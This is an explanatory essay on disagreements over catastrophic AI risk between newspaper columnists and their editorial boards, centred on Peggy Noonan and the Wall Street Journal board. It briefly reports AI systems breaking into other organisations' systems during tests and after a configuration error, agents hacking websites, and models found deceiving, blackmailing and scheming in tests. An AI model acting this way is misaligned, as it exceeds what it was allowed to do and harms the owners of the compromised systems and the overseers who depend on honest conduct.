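# When newspaper columnists and their editorial boards disagree about AI risk

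## Who speaks for a newspaper, and what the AI argument is about

Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan has asked in the paper for a pause of several years in the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). The Journal's editorial board, which writes the paper's unsigned editorials, distrusts AI regulation.

American newspapers have long chosen to publish columnists who disagree with their editorial boards, so readers need to know which writers can speak for the paper to tell where it stands. The dispute here is about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of the people who build the most advanced systems think this possibility is real and near, while others in government and the press think the warnings are exaggerated or self-serving.

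### Four voices in one paper

An argument about AI can reach a newspaper's readers in four forms.

| Voice | Who decides the content | Who signs it | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Reporters and news editors | The reporter | The paper, on the facts; nobody, on matters of opinion |
| Editorial | The editorial board, at some papers with the publisher or owner | Nobody | The publication |
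| Staff column | The columnist, subject to editing | The columnist | The columnist |
| Guest essay (op-ed) | The outside writer, once an opinion editor accepts the piece | The outside writer | The outside writer |

At many large American papers, the news and opinion staffs work under different editors, a separation journalists call the firewall. Kathleen Kingsbury, the opinion editor of The New York Times, reports to the publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, not to the executive editor who runs the newsroom, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. The Wall Street Journal has a similar structure. In July 2020, after 280 of its journalists had asked for a clearer division between news and opinion, the editorial board replied in print that the two departments have separate staffs and editors and that both report to the publisher (Roush, 2020, *WSJ editorial board responds to letter from newsroom*).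 The journalists had objected to the accuracy of particular pieces, including an op-ed on the coronavirus by Mike Pence, then vice president. They worried most about online readers, who don't have print's separate sections to help them tell news from opinion, according to Nieman Lab's *The Wall Street Journal says it wants to help readers identify opinion* (2021). The separation is weaker at some papers. In 2017, the editorial page editor of The Philadelphia Inquirer reported to the paper's editor, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

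An editorial (a leader, in British papers) is the only one of the four that gives the institutional stance, the publication's own position. The board of the Los Angeles Times told readers in *About The Times' editorial board* (2006) that an editorial is the one place where they learn what the paper "thinks as an institution". Zamith explains in *Opinion-Based Journalism* that outlets leave the byline off editorials so that readers take them as the view of the editorial branch, not of whoever drafted them.

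Staff columnists speak only for themselves, even though editors review their work. After Kingsbury took over the Times opinion section in 2020, she added layers of review and more fact-checkers, and the columnist Paul Krugman objected publicly and left, according to CJR's *Almost Persuaded* (2026). Columnists who belong to the editorial board also speak only for themselves in their columns. Holman W. Jenkins Jr. sits on the Journal's editorial board and writes a column there twice a week, according to his contributor page at Fox News. A column he writes about AI gives only his own opinion. He may also have written an unsigned editorial in the same edition, but readers would have no way to tell.

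A newspaper's main role in a guest essay is choosing to publish it. The Times publishes about two dozen a week, by CJR's count, and Kingsbury told Press Gazette that, by her estimate, her section receives at least 1,000 pitches a day. An editor who picks one piece out of hundreds has judged that the argument deserves a hearing, which is far from agreeing with it.

### How a board reaches a position

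*Journalists believe news and opinion are separate* (Lerner, 2020) describes how newspapers usually produce editorials. Writers who specialize in fields such as economics or foreign policy draft them, the board votes on them, and the paper prints them as its official opinion. Often, the board instead settles the topic and the position before anyone starts a draft. The publisher is usually on the board.

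The Washington Post's own account, as it stood in October 2020, put the weight on debate and precedent. The Washington Post's *The Post's View* listed the members by subject, including one, Molly Roberts, for technology and society, and stated that they arrive at the paper's views by debating among themselves. Several op-ed editors joined the discussions too. The members kept in mind the stands of earlier editorials and the "principles that have animated Post editorial boards over time". News reporters and editors never took part, and board members had no role in news coverage. (The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, has since laid down principles for the opinion section himself.)

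In 2006 the Los Angeles Times editorial board had 11 members, who met three times a week for an hour or so. By 2019 it had seven writers and two editors and met just as often, according to UCLA Blueprint's *Landscape* (2019). The paper's owner or executive editor sometimes attended. The members often reached a consensus, but not always.

The Journal's board was much less formal, at least in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times, in *Expertise Rules*, described a morning in 1985 or shortly before when about half a dozen of the Journal's opinion writers wandered in and out of an office for 45 minutes, chatting about issues and leaving conversations in mid-sentence. This was the daily board meeting, but a new intern who had just watched it asked George Melloan, the deputy editor of the page, when the meeting would take place. The board did have explicit principles, though. In the statement that PolitiFact's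 *Wall Street Journal editorial page* reproduces, the board "stands for free trade and sound money" and against "confiscatory taxation".

Newspaper owners differ in how much they involve themselves in editorials. Newsday, the Long Island daily, tells readers that its owners have no part in its editorial positions. Washington City Paper observed that owners can use editorial pages to express their own views, though more often the writers have worked out their own. The publisher of The New York Times has had a say in how its board is designed. Semafor's *The New York Times shakes up its opinion desk* (2025) reported that Sulzberger, Kingsbury and her deputy were considering running fewer editorials and having fewer staff who wrote only editorials. A board that publishes fewer editorials takes positions on fewer subjects, so a paper may have several columnists with firm views on AI but no institutional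 position on it.

A board also has to reconcile an editorial on AI with decades of its editorials on regulation, trade and business, whereas a columnist only has to be consistent with her own past columns. This alone makes some conflict between them likely. Editorials can also hide disagreement within a board, because they don't include dissenting opinions. A board that distrusts AI regulation may include members who argued for it and lost.

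### The page opposite the editorials

The New York Times did more than any other paper to make printed disagreement normal. On September 21, 1970, it opened a page of signed opinion opposite its editorial page, which is where the name "op-ed" comes from. *A Profitable Public Sphere* (Socolow, 2010) traces the idea to 1956, when John B. Oakes, a member of the Times editorial board, received a short article giving the Suez Canal Company's side of the Suez crisis. Oakes liked it but had to turn it down because the paper had no place for such pieces. The rival New York Herald Tribune printed it. Other papers had already run opinion opposite their editorials, notably the New York World in the 1920s, but the World used its own columnists. Oakes wanted outside writers and dissent, which he called "the lifeblood of democracy".

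The paper's executives also had commercial reasons. When the Herald Tribune closed in 1966, Harrison Salisbury, an assistant managing editor at the Times, urged the publisher to consider a platform for "responsible conservative opinion", reasoning that at least half the paper's readers must be Republicans. The publisher, Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, shelved the plan but revived it in 1969, when he was about to raise the paper's price from ten cents to fifteen and hoped the new page would keep readers. He reserved a quarter of the space for a premium advertisement, and in six months the page made a net profit of $112,000. Sulzberger's announcement in July 1970 promised that the page would particularly welcome views "in disagreement with the editorial position of the Times". James Bennet, who ran the opinion section decades later, gave colleagues much the same history in a meeting that HuffPost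 transcribed, saying that with the rival paper going out of business, the Times felt nobody was left to argue the other side.

Staff columnists came onto the page through a compromise. Oakes's plan did not include them, Socolow wrote in *Elegy for Op-Ed*, a later essay for the magazine Reason, but Sulzberger insisted on a column by Anthony Lewis, a Times correspondent. Socolow believes this decision eventually doomed the page, because readers who saw outsiders printed beside Times employees came to see the page as one platform and assume that the paper approved of everyone on it. His account seems right about guest essays. Staff columnists are a harder case, since a paper hires them and keeps them for years, which gives readers better grounds for connecting their views with the paper's.

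In April 2021 the Times retired the term "op-ed" and began calling outside contributions "guest essays". Kingsbury explained that a digital edition has no editorial page for an essay to run opposite, according to TheWrap's *NY Times Rebrands 'Op-Eds' as 'Guest Essays'*.

### What the papers had to take a view on

Two episodes put catastrophic AI risk in front of nearly every opinion editor. The first came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural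 networks. The leading companies went on training, but the letter gave the debate its central term, "pause", which means a halt to training more powerful models, either for a set time or until some condition is met.

The second episode came in September 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal security test. Days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised the systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes both incidents as background to the September episode.

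Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 or 9, depending on the time zone. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp (2026). At both companies he worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. In a series of posts on X he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability that can improve itself. He wrote that people in the industry sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. The posts reached 100 million people within about a day, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). The Journal's newsroom reported the resignation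 at once, from an interview with Coxon. By publishing that report, the paper vouched for the facts of the resignation but took no position on whether Coxon was right.

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Some users of X suspected a publicity campaign for regulation, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence days before. ASCII.jp found no independent evidence that any political group or funder had organised Coxon's posts.

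Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei did not ask for a pause. Pacing, in his sense, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up, while training continues. The Indian Express sets out his three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
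- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with narrow subjects such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories remained free to advance, and he wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. His company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which sceptics could cite to support opposing arguments.

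Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, quickly agreed with Amodei. President Trump disagreed, calling the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax". He argued that whoever wins the AI race wins altogether, and that the only control the country needs is a strong and smart president. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reported other responses from Washington. House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI legislation, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, answered that industries can regulate themselves and that hasty rules would let China win the race. A week after Coxon's posts, the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence".

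This left editorial boards in an odd position, because the heads of rival companies were asking for limits on their own industry while the president was telling them they didn't need any. The Week sorted the first reactions in the press under separate headings for editorials and columnists. Among the editorials, the Financial Times wanted governments and companies to act, while National Review, a conservative magazine, distrusted market leaders who ask for regulation. The columnists were a looser group that included Brian Beutler, who was writing in his own newsletter and had no editorial board to disagree with.

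## What counts as a divergence

A divergence is a conflict between a staff columnist and the editorial board of the same outlet, over the same question and in the same period. Newspapers contradict each other every day, and guest writers contradict the papers that print them. A conflict inside one outlet is more curious, because the same organisation pays for both opinions. Two articles form a divergence only if they meet four conditions:

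- The columnist works for the outlet whose board wrote the editorial.
- One article is a signed column by a staff columnist, and the other is an unsigned editorial.
- Both articles answer the same question, and nobody could consistently accept both answers.
- Both articles come from the same period, so the writers had much the same facts in front of them.

A column and an editorial should meet the condition about dates only if nothing happened between them that would give a reasonable writer grounds to change their answer. Applying this test takes judgment, and two people sorting the same articles will sometimes disagree. A fixed window of three months would be easier to apply, but it would pair a column from August 2026 with an editorial from October, although Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came in between.

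### Who is a columnist?

The press uses the word "columnist" loosely. When The Week collected reactions to the warnings of September 2026, it put five writers under the heading "What the columnists said".

| Writer | Outlet | Role | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy Perrigo | Time | Reporter | The summer's incidents showed how capable AI had become |
| Herb Scribner | Axios | Reporter | Safety experts fear both malicious users and a loss of human control |
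| Shakeel Hashim | The Guardian | Outside contributor | Every company would gain if all slowed down, but each has a reason to cheat, so government must act |
| Brian Beutler | His own Substack newsletter | Newsletter writer | Trump's interest in propping up the economy leads him to do nothing |
| Stephen Witt | The New York Times | Outside contributor | The world has a short time to act, as it did in early 2020 before Covid spread |

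None of the five is a staff columnist at a paper with an editorial board. Scribner mostly relayed what experts fear, as a reporter would. None of them was writing for the Financial Times or National Review, whose editorials the roundup quoted.

The Week's headings work well enough for showing readers a range of arguments, as it intended, but they would mislead anyone who used them to compare columnists with editorial boards. Although the writers in the table sound more worried than National Review's editors, that is a difference between publications.

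### Four questions in one "position"

People often speak of a writer's position on AI risk as if it were one thing. It combines answers to at least four questions:

- Danger: how much harm could AI do, up to and including human extinction?
- Timing: how soon could that happen?
- Remedy: what should governments do about it?
- Trust: can the public believe AI companies when they warn about their own products?

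Many writers give a mixed set of answers, rather than accepting the danger, strict laws and the executives' word together or rejecting all three. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a commentary from the L.A. Times business section, argues for regulation and against trusting the companies that ask for it. It says AI executives welcome rules as long as they have designed the rules themselves. It cites Sam Altman's call for a "lighter touch" and a long record of governments acting only after the damage, from hydraulic mining in California to the stock market crash of 1929. The same page promoted a column by Michael Hiltzik whose headline denied that AI would extinguish humanity on its own. Somebody who agreed with both articles would be sceptical about the danger, in favour of regulation and suspicious of the companies.

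Two people can also agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. Coxon and Amodei are both alarmed, but Coxon was open to a temporary ban, while Amodei wants only a slower pace. If one were a columnist and the other wrote the same paper's editorials, they would diverge only on the remedy.

Disagreements about timing can look like disagreements about remedies. A columnist who expects a catastrophe within three years and a board that expects one in thirty years may want very different laws this year, even if they agree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

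The remedy has to be specific, because "regulation" covers measures that have little in common. In *America should not imprison frontier AI* (July 2026), for example, The Economist accepted that AI might cause a calamity, and mentioned hacking and bioterrorism, but opposed a permanent block on the release of the most capable models. It argued that a block would be unworkable because Chinese models were only months behind, and undesirable because the few people with access to the restricted models would gain great power and the eventual release would come as a shock. It preferred a period of testing followed by release in stages, with industry bodies doing the technical work under government supervision.

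This position is compatible with a pause, though it sounds like the opposite. The Economist was writing about the release of finished models, and a pause stops the training of new ones. A government could halt training for two years and still allow the release of every existing model. The magazine's remark that societies adapt best to gradual improvement could even support slower training.

A warning can be sincere and wrong, so we should also separate trust in someone's sincerity from trust in their judgment. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, an interview about his history of the race to build human-level AI, the journalist Kevin Roose said that Amodei was sincere in comparing AI to the atomic bomb and in wanting the "good guys" to build it first, but Roose did not think it was his place to say whether Amodei was right.

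People can also believe a warning while distrusting the company it concerns. John Thornhill, who writes for the Financial Times, for example, took the alarm seriously in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) partly because former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were saying that these companies could not be trusted with safety. A researcher who recorded only whether Thornhill "trusts the industry" would miss that.

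### A conflict that fails the test

Two articles from Bloomberg's opinion section seem at first to diverge. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (April 29, 2026), the editorial board opposed new taxes meant to slow the replacement of workers by AI. It argued that innovation raises productivity and so makes higher living standards possible. Slowing AI, the board wrote, would make no more sense than delaying electrification in the 1880s would have, and the United States would fall behind countries that pressed on. The Miami Herald reprinted the editorial in full under the same headline.

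The board also considered a more moderate case for the tax, that it could favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. It replied that most jobs consist of many tasks and that automating one frees the worker for others, so no tax could reliably separate help from replacement. The editorial, which ended "Hold it back, and everybody loses", said governments should instead make it easier for people to change jobs, with fewer licensing rules, better support for retraining and a larger tax credit for low earners.

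Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, had seemed to argue the reverse in a November 2024 column, which the Taipei Times reprinted. OpenAI's next model was reportedly not much better at coding than GPT-4, and Google was seeing only small gains. Olson thought a slowdown could be useful, calling it "a much-needed break for everyone else". She wrote that technologies tend to progress slowly at first, then rapidly, then more slowly again as they change character. A slower period would give businesses time to reorganise around existing models and regulators time to write better rules, she argued, and it might lead developers to measure safety as well as capability.

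Those two endings answer different questions, though side by side they look like a disagreement between a columnist and her board. The board was asking whether the government should tax AI to protect jobs, while Olson was asking whether it would be bad if progress slowed down by itself. She did not propose that anyone slow it, and by "a pause for AI" she meant a lull. The articles also concern different kinds of speed, since the board cared about how fast businesses adopt AI and Olson about how fast new models improve. If the models stopped improving for a year while businesses rushed to use the existing ones, the board and Olson could both be content.

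The dates are also a problem, because the articles appeared seventeen months apart and Olson's relied on reports that progress was levelling off. By July 2026 The Economist was describing the newest models as extraordinarily good hackers. Olson's view of a plateau in 2024 is poor evidence of her view of AI policy in the spring of 2026.

A later column is a closer match. By March 2026 Olson was arguing that people should judge AI's effects by productivity figures, hiring rates and rigorous studies rather than testimony. She expected the impact to be "uneven, gradual and impossible to predict". The board agreed that nobody could predict the details, but it warned of especially abrupt shifts in the demand for labour. "Gradual" and "abrupt" are in tension, and the outlet, types of article and period all fit. This might count as a mild divergence about the job market, but not about catastrophic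 risk, which neither the editorial nor the 2024 column discussed.

### Hard cases

Some writers and publications are difficult to classify even when their opinions are clear.

Kevin Roose was a New York Times columnist, but he seems to have worked on the paper's news side, not in its opinion section. Roush (2026), in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*, reported in June that Roose, a columnist there since 2017, would leave in August. In *NY Times hires editor for tech news show "Hard Fork"* (2026), Roush reported that a Times memo about Roose's podcast, Hard Fork, came from the paper's deputy director of "newsroom shows". Roose calls himself a former technology columnist on his website, while CBS News called him a longtime tech reporter.

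Opinion editors don't hire or edit newsroom columnists, so when one contradicts the editorial board, the opinion editors haven't chosen to print a dissenter. A study of how opinion pages handle disagreement should list such cases separately, but a study of readers should probably count them, because few readers know which department employs a columnist. Nothing Roose has published since August counts as a divergence, because he no longer works for the Times.

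The Economist leaves the byline off nearly everything, including its news reports, so a missing byline doesn't mark an editorial as it does in most newspapers. Readers have to identify its official positions by the section they appear in, called Leaders. Its regular columns carry pen names, such as Schumpeter for the one on business. If Schumpeter contradicted a leader on AI, the disagreement would be real, but it would fall just short of a divergence because readers would see no named person dissenting from the institution. Reprints can also omit the section heading. The Australian site The Nightly credited the July article only to "The Economist", though it reads like a leader and almost certainly was one.

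A column cannot diverge from an editorial board that has published no position on the question. The board's members may all have views on AI, and a reader who knows its record on banking or drug regulation may feel able to guess them, but a guess is not enough to establish a divergence. A board may also address one question about AI and not another. In its April editorial, Bloomberg's board took a clear position on taxing AI and none on whether AI could cause mass death. Old positions are harder to classify, but the rule about dates suggests treating a board as silent if its last editorial on the question came before an event that might have changed its mind.

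Reprints cause the most trouble in practice because they separate a column from the outlet that first published it. The Taipei Times carries columns by two Bloomberg writers, Olson and Thorbecke (2024), at web addresses that include the word "editorials". Thorbecke's column is about scientists who warned that a loss of control over AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and Thorbecke thought the risk too high to dismiss entirely. A program that sorted articles by web address would record this as the official view of a Taiwanese newspaper. Thorbecke's column ends with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the opinion of Bloomberg's editorial board, but the reprint of Olson's column ends with only a line about her career.

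Newspapers also reprint editorials from other outlets. The Miami Herald printed Bloomberg's editorial on taxes with the label "Editorial" and a closing note about "The Editorial Board" that does not name the board. Readers could easily take it for the Herald's own. Tracing every article to the outlet that first published it avoids this mistake. Olson and Thorbecke are then matched with Bloomberg's board, and Thornhill's column in The Straits Times is matched with the board of the Financial Times.

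### Why nobody knows how common divergence is

Anyone who searches for columnists who contradict their editorial boards will find some striking examples, but will miss the many columns that agree with the board or deal with something else. Such examples prove that divergence happens. To learn how often it happens, a researcher would need every editorial and every staff column on AI from the chosen papers over a set period.

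The researcher would also have to decide what to count. Suppose a paper's ten columnists publish 40 columns on AI in a year, 20 of them discuss what government should do, and five of those 20 contradict the board. Those five are 12.5% of all the AI columns, or 25% of the 20 that discuss government action. If one columnist wrote all five, then one columnist in ten disagreed with the board. All three figures are correct, so a writer could choose whichever best supported their argument.

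No published study seems to have compared a paper's editorials on AI with its own staff columns. The largest studies of AI in the press measure news coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how often outlets in six countries report on different risks and, for the United States, examines whether this varies with an outlet's politics. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of North American coverage and risks to society in 50.9%. These figures measure how often a subject comes up, so an article that ridiculed the idea of extinction could add to the 6.7% just as much as one that took it seriously.

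Two smaller studies look at opinion pages. In one of them, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched a Swedish press archive for pieces mentioning AI that were published in the debate and opinion sections between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, of which only 74 were about AI. Three readers then sorted these by the kind of risk at the centre of the argument. Eleven were about long-term risk, 31 about short-term risk, and the other 32 made no central argument about risk.

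The contributors were academics, business people, politicians and members of campaigning organisations, so the sample can't be used to compare staff columnists with editorials. The categories also mix danger with timing. Bruinsma and colleagues put existential threats under "long-term", a label that would fit poorly with Coxon's warning about this decade. One prolific writer can also have a large effect on a small sample. Four of the 11 articles on long-term risk came from mathematicians, and the same person wrote all four.

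*Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Pakistani Newspapers* (Abbas and Ashfaq, 2025) examined 37 opinion columns published in Dawn, Pakistan Today and The Nation between January 2023 and January 2024. It rated 12 as positive about AI, nine as negative and 16 as neutral. Of the 11 columns that weighed AI's risks against its rewards, six were negative. This study has no editorials to compare with the columns either, and its ratings combine separate questions. Opposition to banning AI counted as positive and talk of biological warfare as negative, so a columnist who feared AI-made weapons but thought a ban would fail might have been rated neutral.

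A proper count of divergences looks feasible, but it would take a lot of reading. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) uses a collection of opinion articles published in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post from August 2022 to September 2025. The study was designed to detect text written by AI and sorts articles into only 17 broad topics, so someone would still have to pick out the pieces on AI risk and separate editorials from staff columns and guest essays. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, counted 310 guest pieces at the same three papers in about a month, not including editorials or staff columns. A keyword search would reduce the number of articles to read, but in Sweden more than three-quarters of the articles that mentioned AI were about something else.

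## The Wall Street Journal: a columnist for a pause, a board against regulation

In 2023, Peggy Noonan called for a pause of several years. She has written about AI repeatedly since then, and her views on the danger and the people behind it have changed less than her views on what should be done. In May 2026, the Journal's board explained its distrust of AI regulation in an editorial about the Pope. By the test set out above, whether Noonan and the board disagree depends on which of her columns we compare with that editorial.

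### Years, not months

Noonan's *A Six-Month AI Pause?* responded to the Future of Life Institute's open letter at the end of March 2023, the week the letter became news. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the letter's request for a six-month pause divided AI's critics from each other as well as from its boosters. Noonan agreed with the signers but thought six months would not be enough, writing, "Pause it for a few years." The signers had asked for six months as a minimum, so she was extending their demand.

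Noonan argued in part that nobody controls the technology. She wrote that its creators do not fully understand how it works, and that nobody knows how to regulate it or even what exactly to regulate. She cited Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had produced fantasies about hacking computers and told him it loved him. She also cited a Journal article in which former secretary of state Henry Kissinger asked what would happen if people could not completely control AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom she cited as well, had told CBS News it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

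This was weak evidence for halting an industry for years. Roose had been trying to draw out the chatbot's "shadow self", and his transcript showed what it could write, which is quite different from what it could do. Kissinger had only asked a question, and Hinton had only declined to rule out a possibility.

Noonan spent more of the column on the character of the people in charge. She wrote that the men who built the big internet companies were now setting the moral limits for AI simply because they were making it. She went through accusations against Meta and Google, including the Journal's own report that Facebook knew Instagram was toxic for some teenage girls and changed almost nothing. She found the industry's leaders, in general, "morally and ethically shallow", and expected AI to be as benign or as malignant as its creators.

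Noonan's case is weaker because she never mentions OpenAI, which had made GPT-4, and mentions Microsoft only because of Bing. She was judging the builders of the newest systems largely by what other companies had done with social media and search. But an argument about the builders' character has an advantage over one about danger, because it doesn't require extinction to be likely. Anyone who thinks the wrong people are in charge of a powerful technology has a reason to want time to replace them. That would also explain why she wanted a pause of years. She proposed bringing in advisers from around the world, perhaps in a "World Congress", which could hardly have met and agreed on anything by September 2023.

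Noonan did not say who would enforce the pause, what would end it or what to do if China refused to take part. She thought that because nobody knows what to regulate, AI developers should stop until somebody understands the technology. A sceptic about government could accept the same premise and conclude that officials should not regulate a technology they don't understand.

### From jobs to dread

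By August 2025 Noonan was writing about AI's effect on jobs. Her column *AI Is Here, and a Quiet Havoc Has Begun* cited reports that some new economics PhDs could not find jobs, that the consulting firm McKinsey expected to have one AI agent for every employee, and that Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses. The writer John Ellis had guessed that the banks, law firms and brokers he drove past in Connecticut would employ 10% to 25% fewer people within two or three years. Noonan thought AI's effect on jobs was the biggest domestic political story of the time, and that politicians were unprepared because they had learned to think of unemployment as rising and falling with the economy.

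She also cited *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project that superhuman AI would change the world more than the Industrial Revolution had. Her column drew on the forecast for the speed of the change but did not mention loss of control over AI.

Noonan asked ChatGPT for remedies. She called two of its suggestions, retraining and temporary income support for displaced workers, "sound", and noted that they had been around for a while. A third was to look at ways of sharing profits. She predicted that the enormous cost of AI would force a debate about sharing the companies' profits, and that this would become one of the great political battles of the coming years. She did not take a side in that debate or mention a pause.

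Noonan's dread returned in February 2026. In *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, she compared the public to people on a beach who see a huge wave coming and don't know which way to run. Two essays had alarmed her. In one, which ran to 19,000 words, Dario Amodei wrote that AI was developing faster than expected, that Anthropic's tests had found deception, blackmail and scheming by models, and that he worried most about AI's help with biological weapons. In the other, "Something Big is Happening", Matt Shumer, an AI executive and investor, wrote that AI could now do his job and would soon do much of the work people do on screens.

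The column appeared in the Journal on February 14, according to a blogger who read it the next day. Six Foot Turkey's *Peak AI Panic is Back* (2026) called it gripping but said that by the second half Noonan was just paraphrasing Shumer. That criticism is fair, since her summary of his essay fills nearly half the column and she tests few of his claims against anyone else's.

Noonan proposed no policy in the column. Its only practical advice comes from Shumer, who tells workers to learn to use the best models on real tasks and to lean towards work that needs physical presence, long-standing trust or a licence. That advice assumes that AI will disrupt their jobs. Noonan may still have favoured a pause, but the column doesn't mention her earlier call for one.

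Her suspicion of the industry had faded less. She was grateful for Amodei's writing, which seemed careful and factual, but detected an undercurrent of "Ya can't say I didn't tell ya!" She thought AI executives were good at issuing warnings that shift responsibility to others. She repeated a question that Ross Douthat of The New York Times had wanted to ask AI's creators, "Are you on my side?", and wondered whether they or their creation was in control.

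### A blunder and a guarantee

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on pacing, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. He said he would encourage AI rather than rein it in. A column that week called this "a blunder for the ages". Mint, an Indian business daily that republishes Journal articles, carried it without a byline. The column is almost certainly Noonan's, judging by its prose, its complaints about AI "titans", which also appear in her signed columns, and its reference to what "this newspaper" had reported. The following paragraphs treat it as hers.

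She thought Trump's position was ignorant and careless, because if the fears about AI are right, survival is at stake and the economic benefits are beside the point. She also thought he was taking a political risk by betting that nothing would go wrong during his presidency. If something terrible happened, everyone would know the decision had been his. The political objection is easier to defend, because it requires only one serious accident before January 2029, which is much more likely than human extinction.

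Noonan also had better evidence in 2026 than in 2023, when she had relied on a chatbot that wrote about hacking. The Australian government and a safety laboratory had just reported at least four previously unknown incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had hacked into websites.

Noonan now suggested a different remedy, writing that "maybe companies could sell their products only once they've guaranteed they're safe". This came soon after her account of a CNN interview in which Hinton said the government should treat AI products as it treats drugs, which companies can't release until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them safe. Noonan's version is stricter if "guaranteed" is taken literally. The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the known risks, and many approved drugs occasionally kill people. No developer could honestly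 guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm, so the rule might amount to a ban on selling new models. If it only meant passing tests, it would be a fairly ordinary safety regulation.

A rule about sales would also miss some of the danger because, as with The Economist's position on releasing models, it matters which stage of development the rule covers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, which a ban on selling them would not have prevented. Such a ban could slow the training of new models by cutting off the revenue that pays for it, but a company with patient investors could keep training and using models it was not allowed to sell.

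Noonan had not entirely dropped the idea of a pause. She found it "unbelievably strange" that observers accept that Altman, Amodei and Musk can't "halt and agree" on a shared safety regime because they compete with and dislike each other. In 2023 she had wanted the world to take the decision away from the industry's leaders, but now she scolded them for not making it together. Nothing suggests that she had come to trust them. She complained that they plead for regulation knowing they won't get it, which lets them get credit for saying the right thing while they carry on.

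She also had doubts about governments. The Journal had reported an international plan to regulate AI, which she found encouraging, but she feared what she called "AI Theater", in which executives warn, officials vow, and the resulting commission or framework can't keep up with the laboratories. She compared it to airport staff making a show of patting down passengers. Opponents of regulation could use the same argument, but Noonan used it to ask for something "more dramatic" than a framework.

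Noonan returned to the companies' motives in her October 15 Journal column, where she asked what AI was invented to do. Part of her answer was "Because we can". She accepted that the benefits were real, but thought that the talk of benefits and risks hid the builders' desire for power and wealth and the pleasure of solving hard problems. By then she was giving concrete examples of danger, such as AI agents hacking the electric grid that serves Chicago so thoroughly that it would not fully recover for months. In a November 5 column about the midterm elections, she mentioned AI in only one sentence, as an extra source of "existential dread" for voters.

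Noonan has been suspicious of AI's builders in nearly everything she has written on the subject, but her remedy has changed. She first proposed a pause of years, then help for displaced workers, then offered no remedy, and later proposed a condition on sales and a halt agreed among the companies. Calling her a supporter of a pause is accurate for 2023 and roughly right for September 2026, but not for the columns in between.

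### The board answers the Pope

The board argued against regulation in response to Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on May 25, 2026. In this formal letter of Catholic teaching, the pope called for robust regulation of AI and for developers to work for the common good instead of profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026).

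The board replied within days, in The Wall Street Journal's *Pope Leo's AI Manifesto* (2026). The blog Free Market Alternative labelled it an editorial and copied several passages and the subheading, in which the board welcomed the Pope's defence of human agency "but not his faith in the state". A second blog post, A Plebe's Site's *The Pope's Encyclical* (2026), also attributed the piece to the Journal's editors, but quoted different passages and was harder on the Pope than the board was.

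The board conceded that AI can do real harm, though the harms it named fall far short of mass death. According to A Plebe's Site, the board found it "hard to dispute" that AI has harmful uses, such as manipulating information and violating privacy. It also repeated, without apparent objection, the Pope's warning that AI can reproduce the biases of the people who design it.

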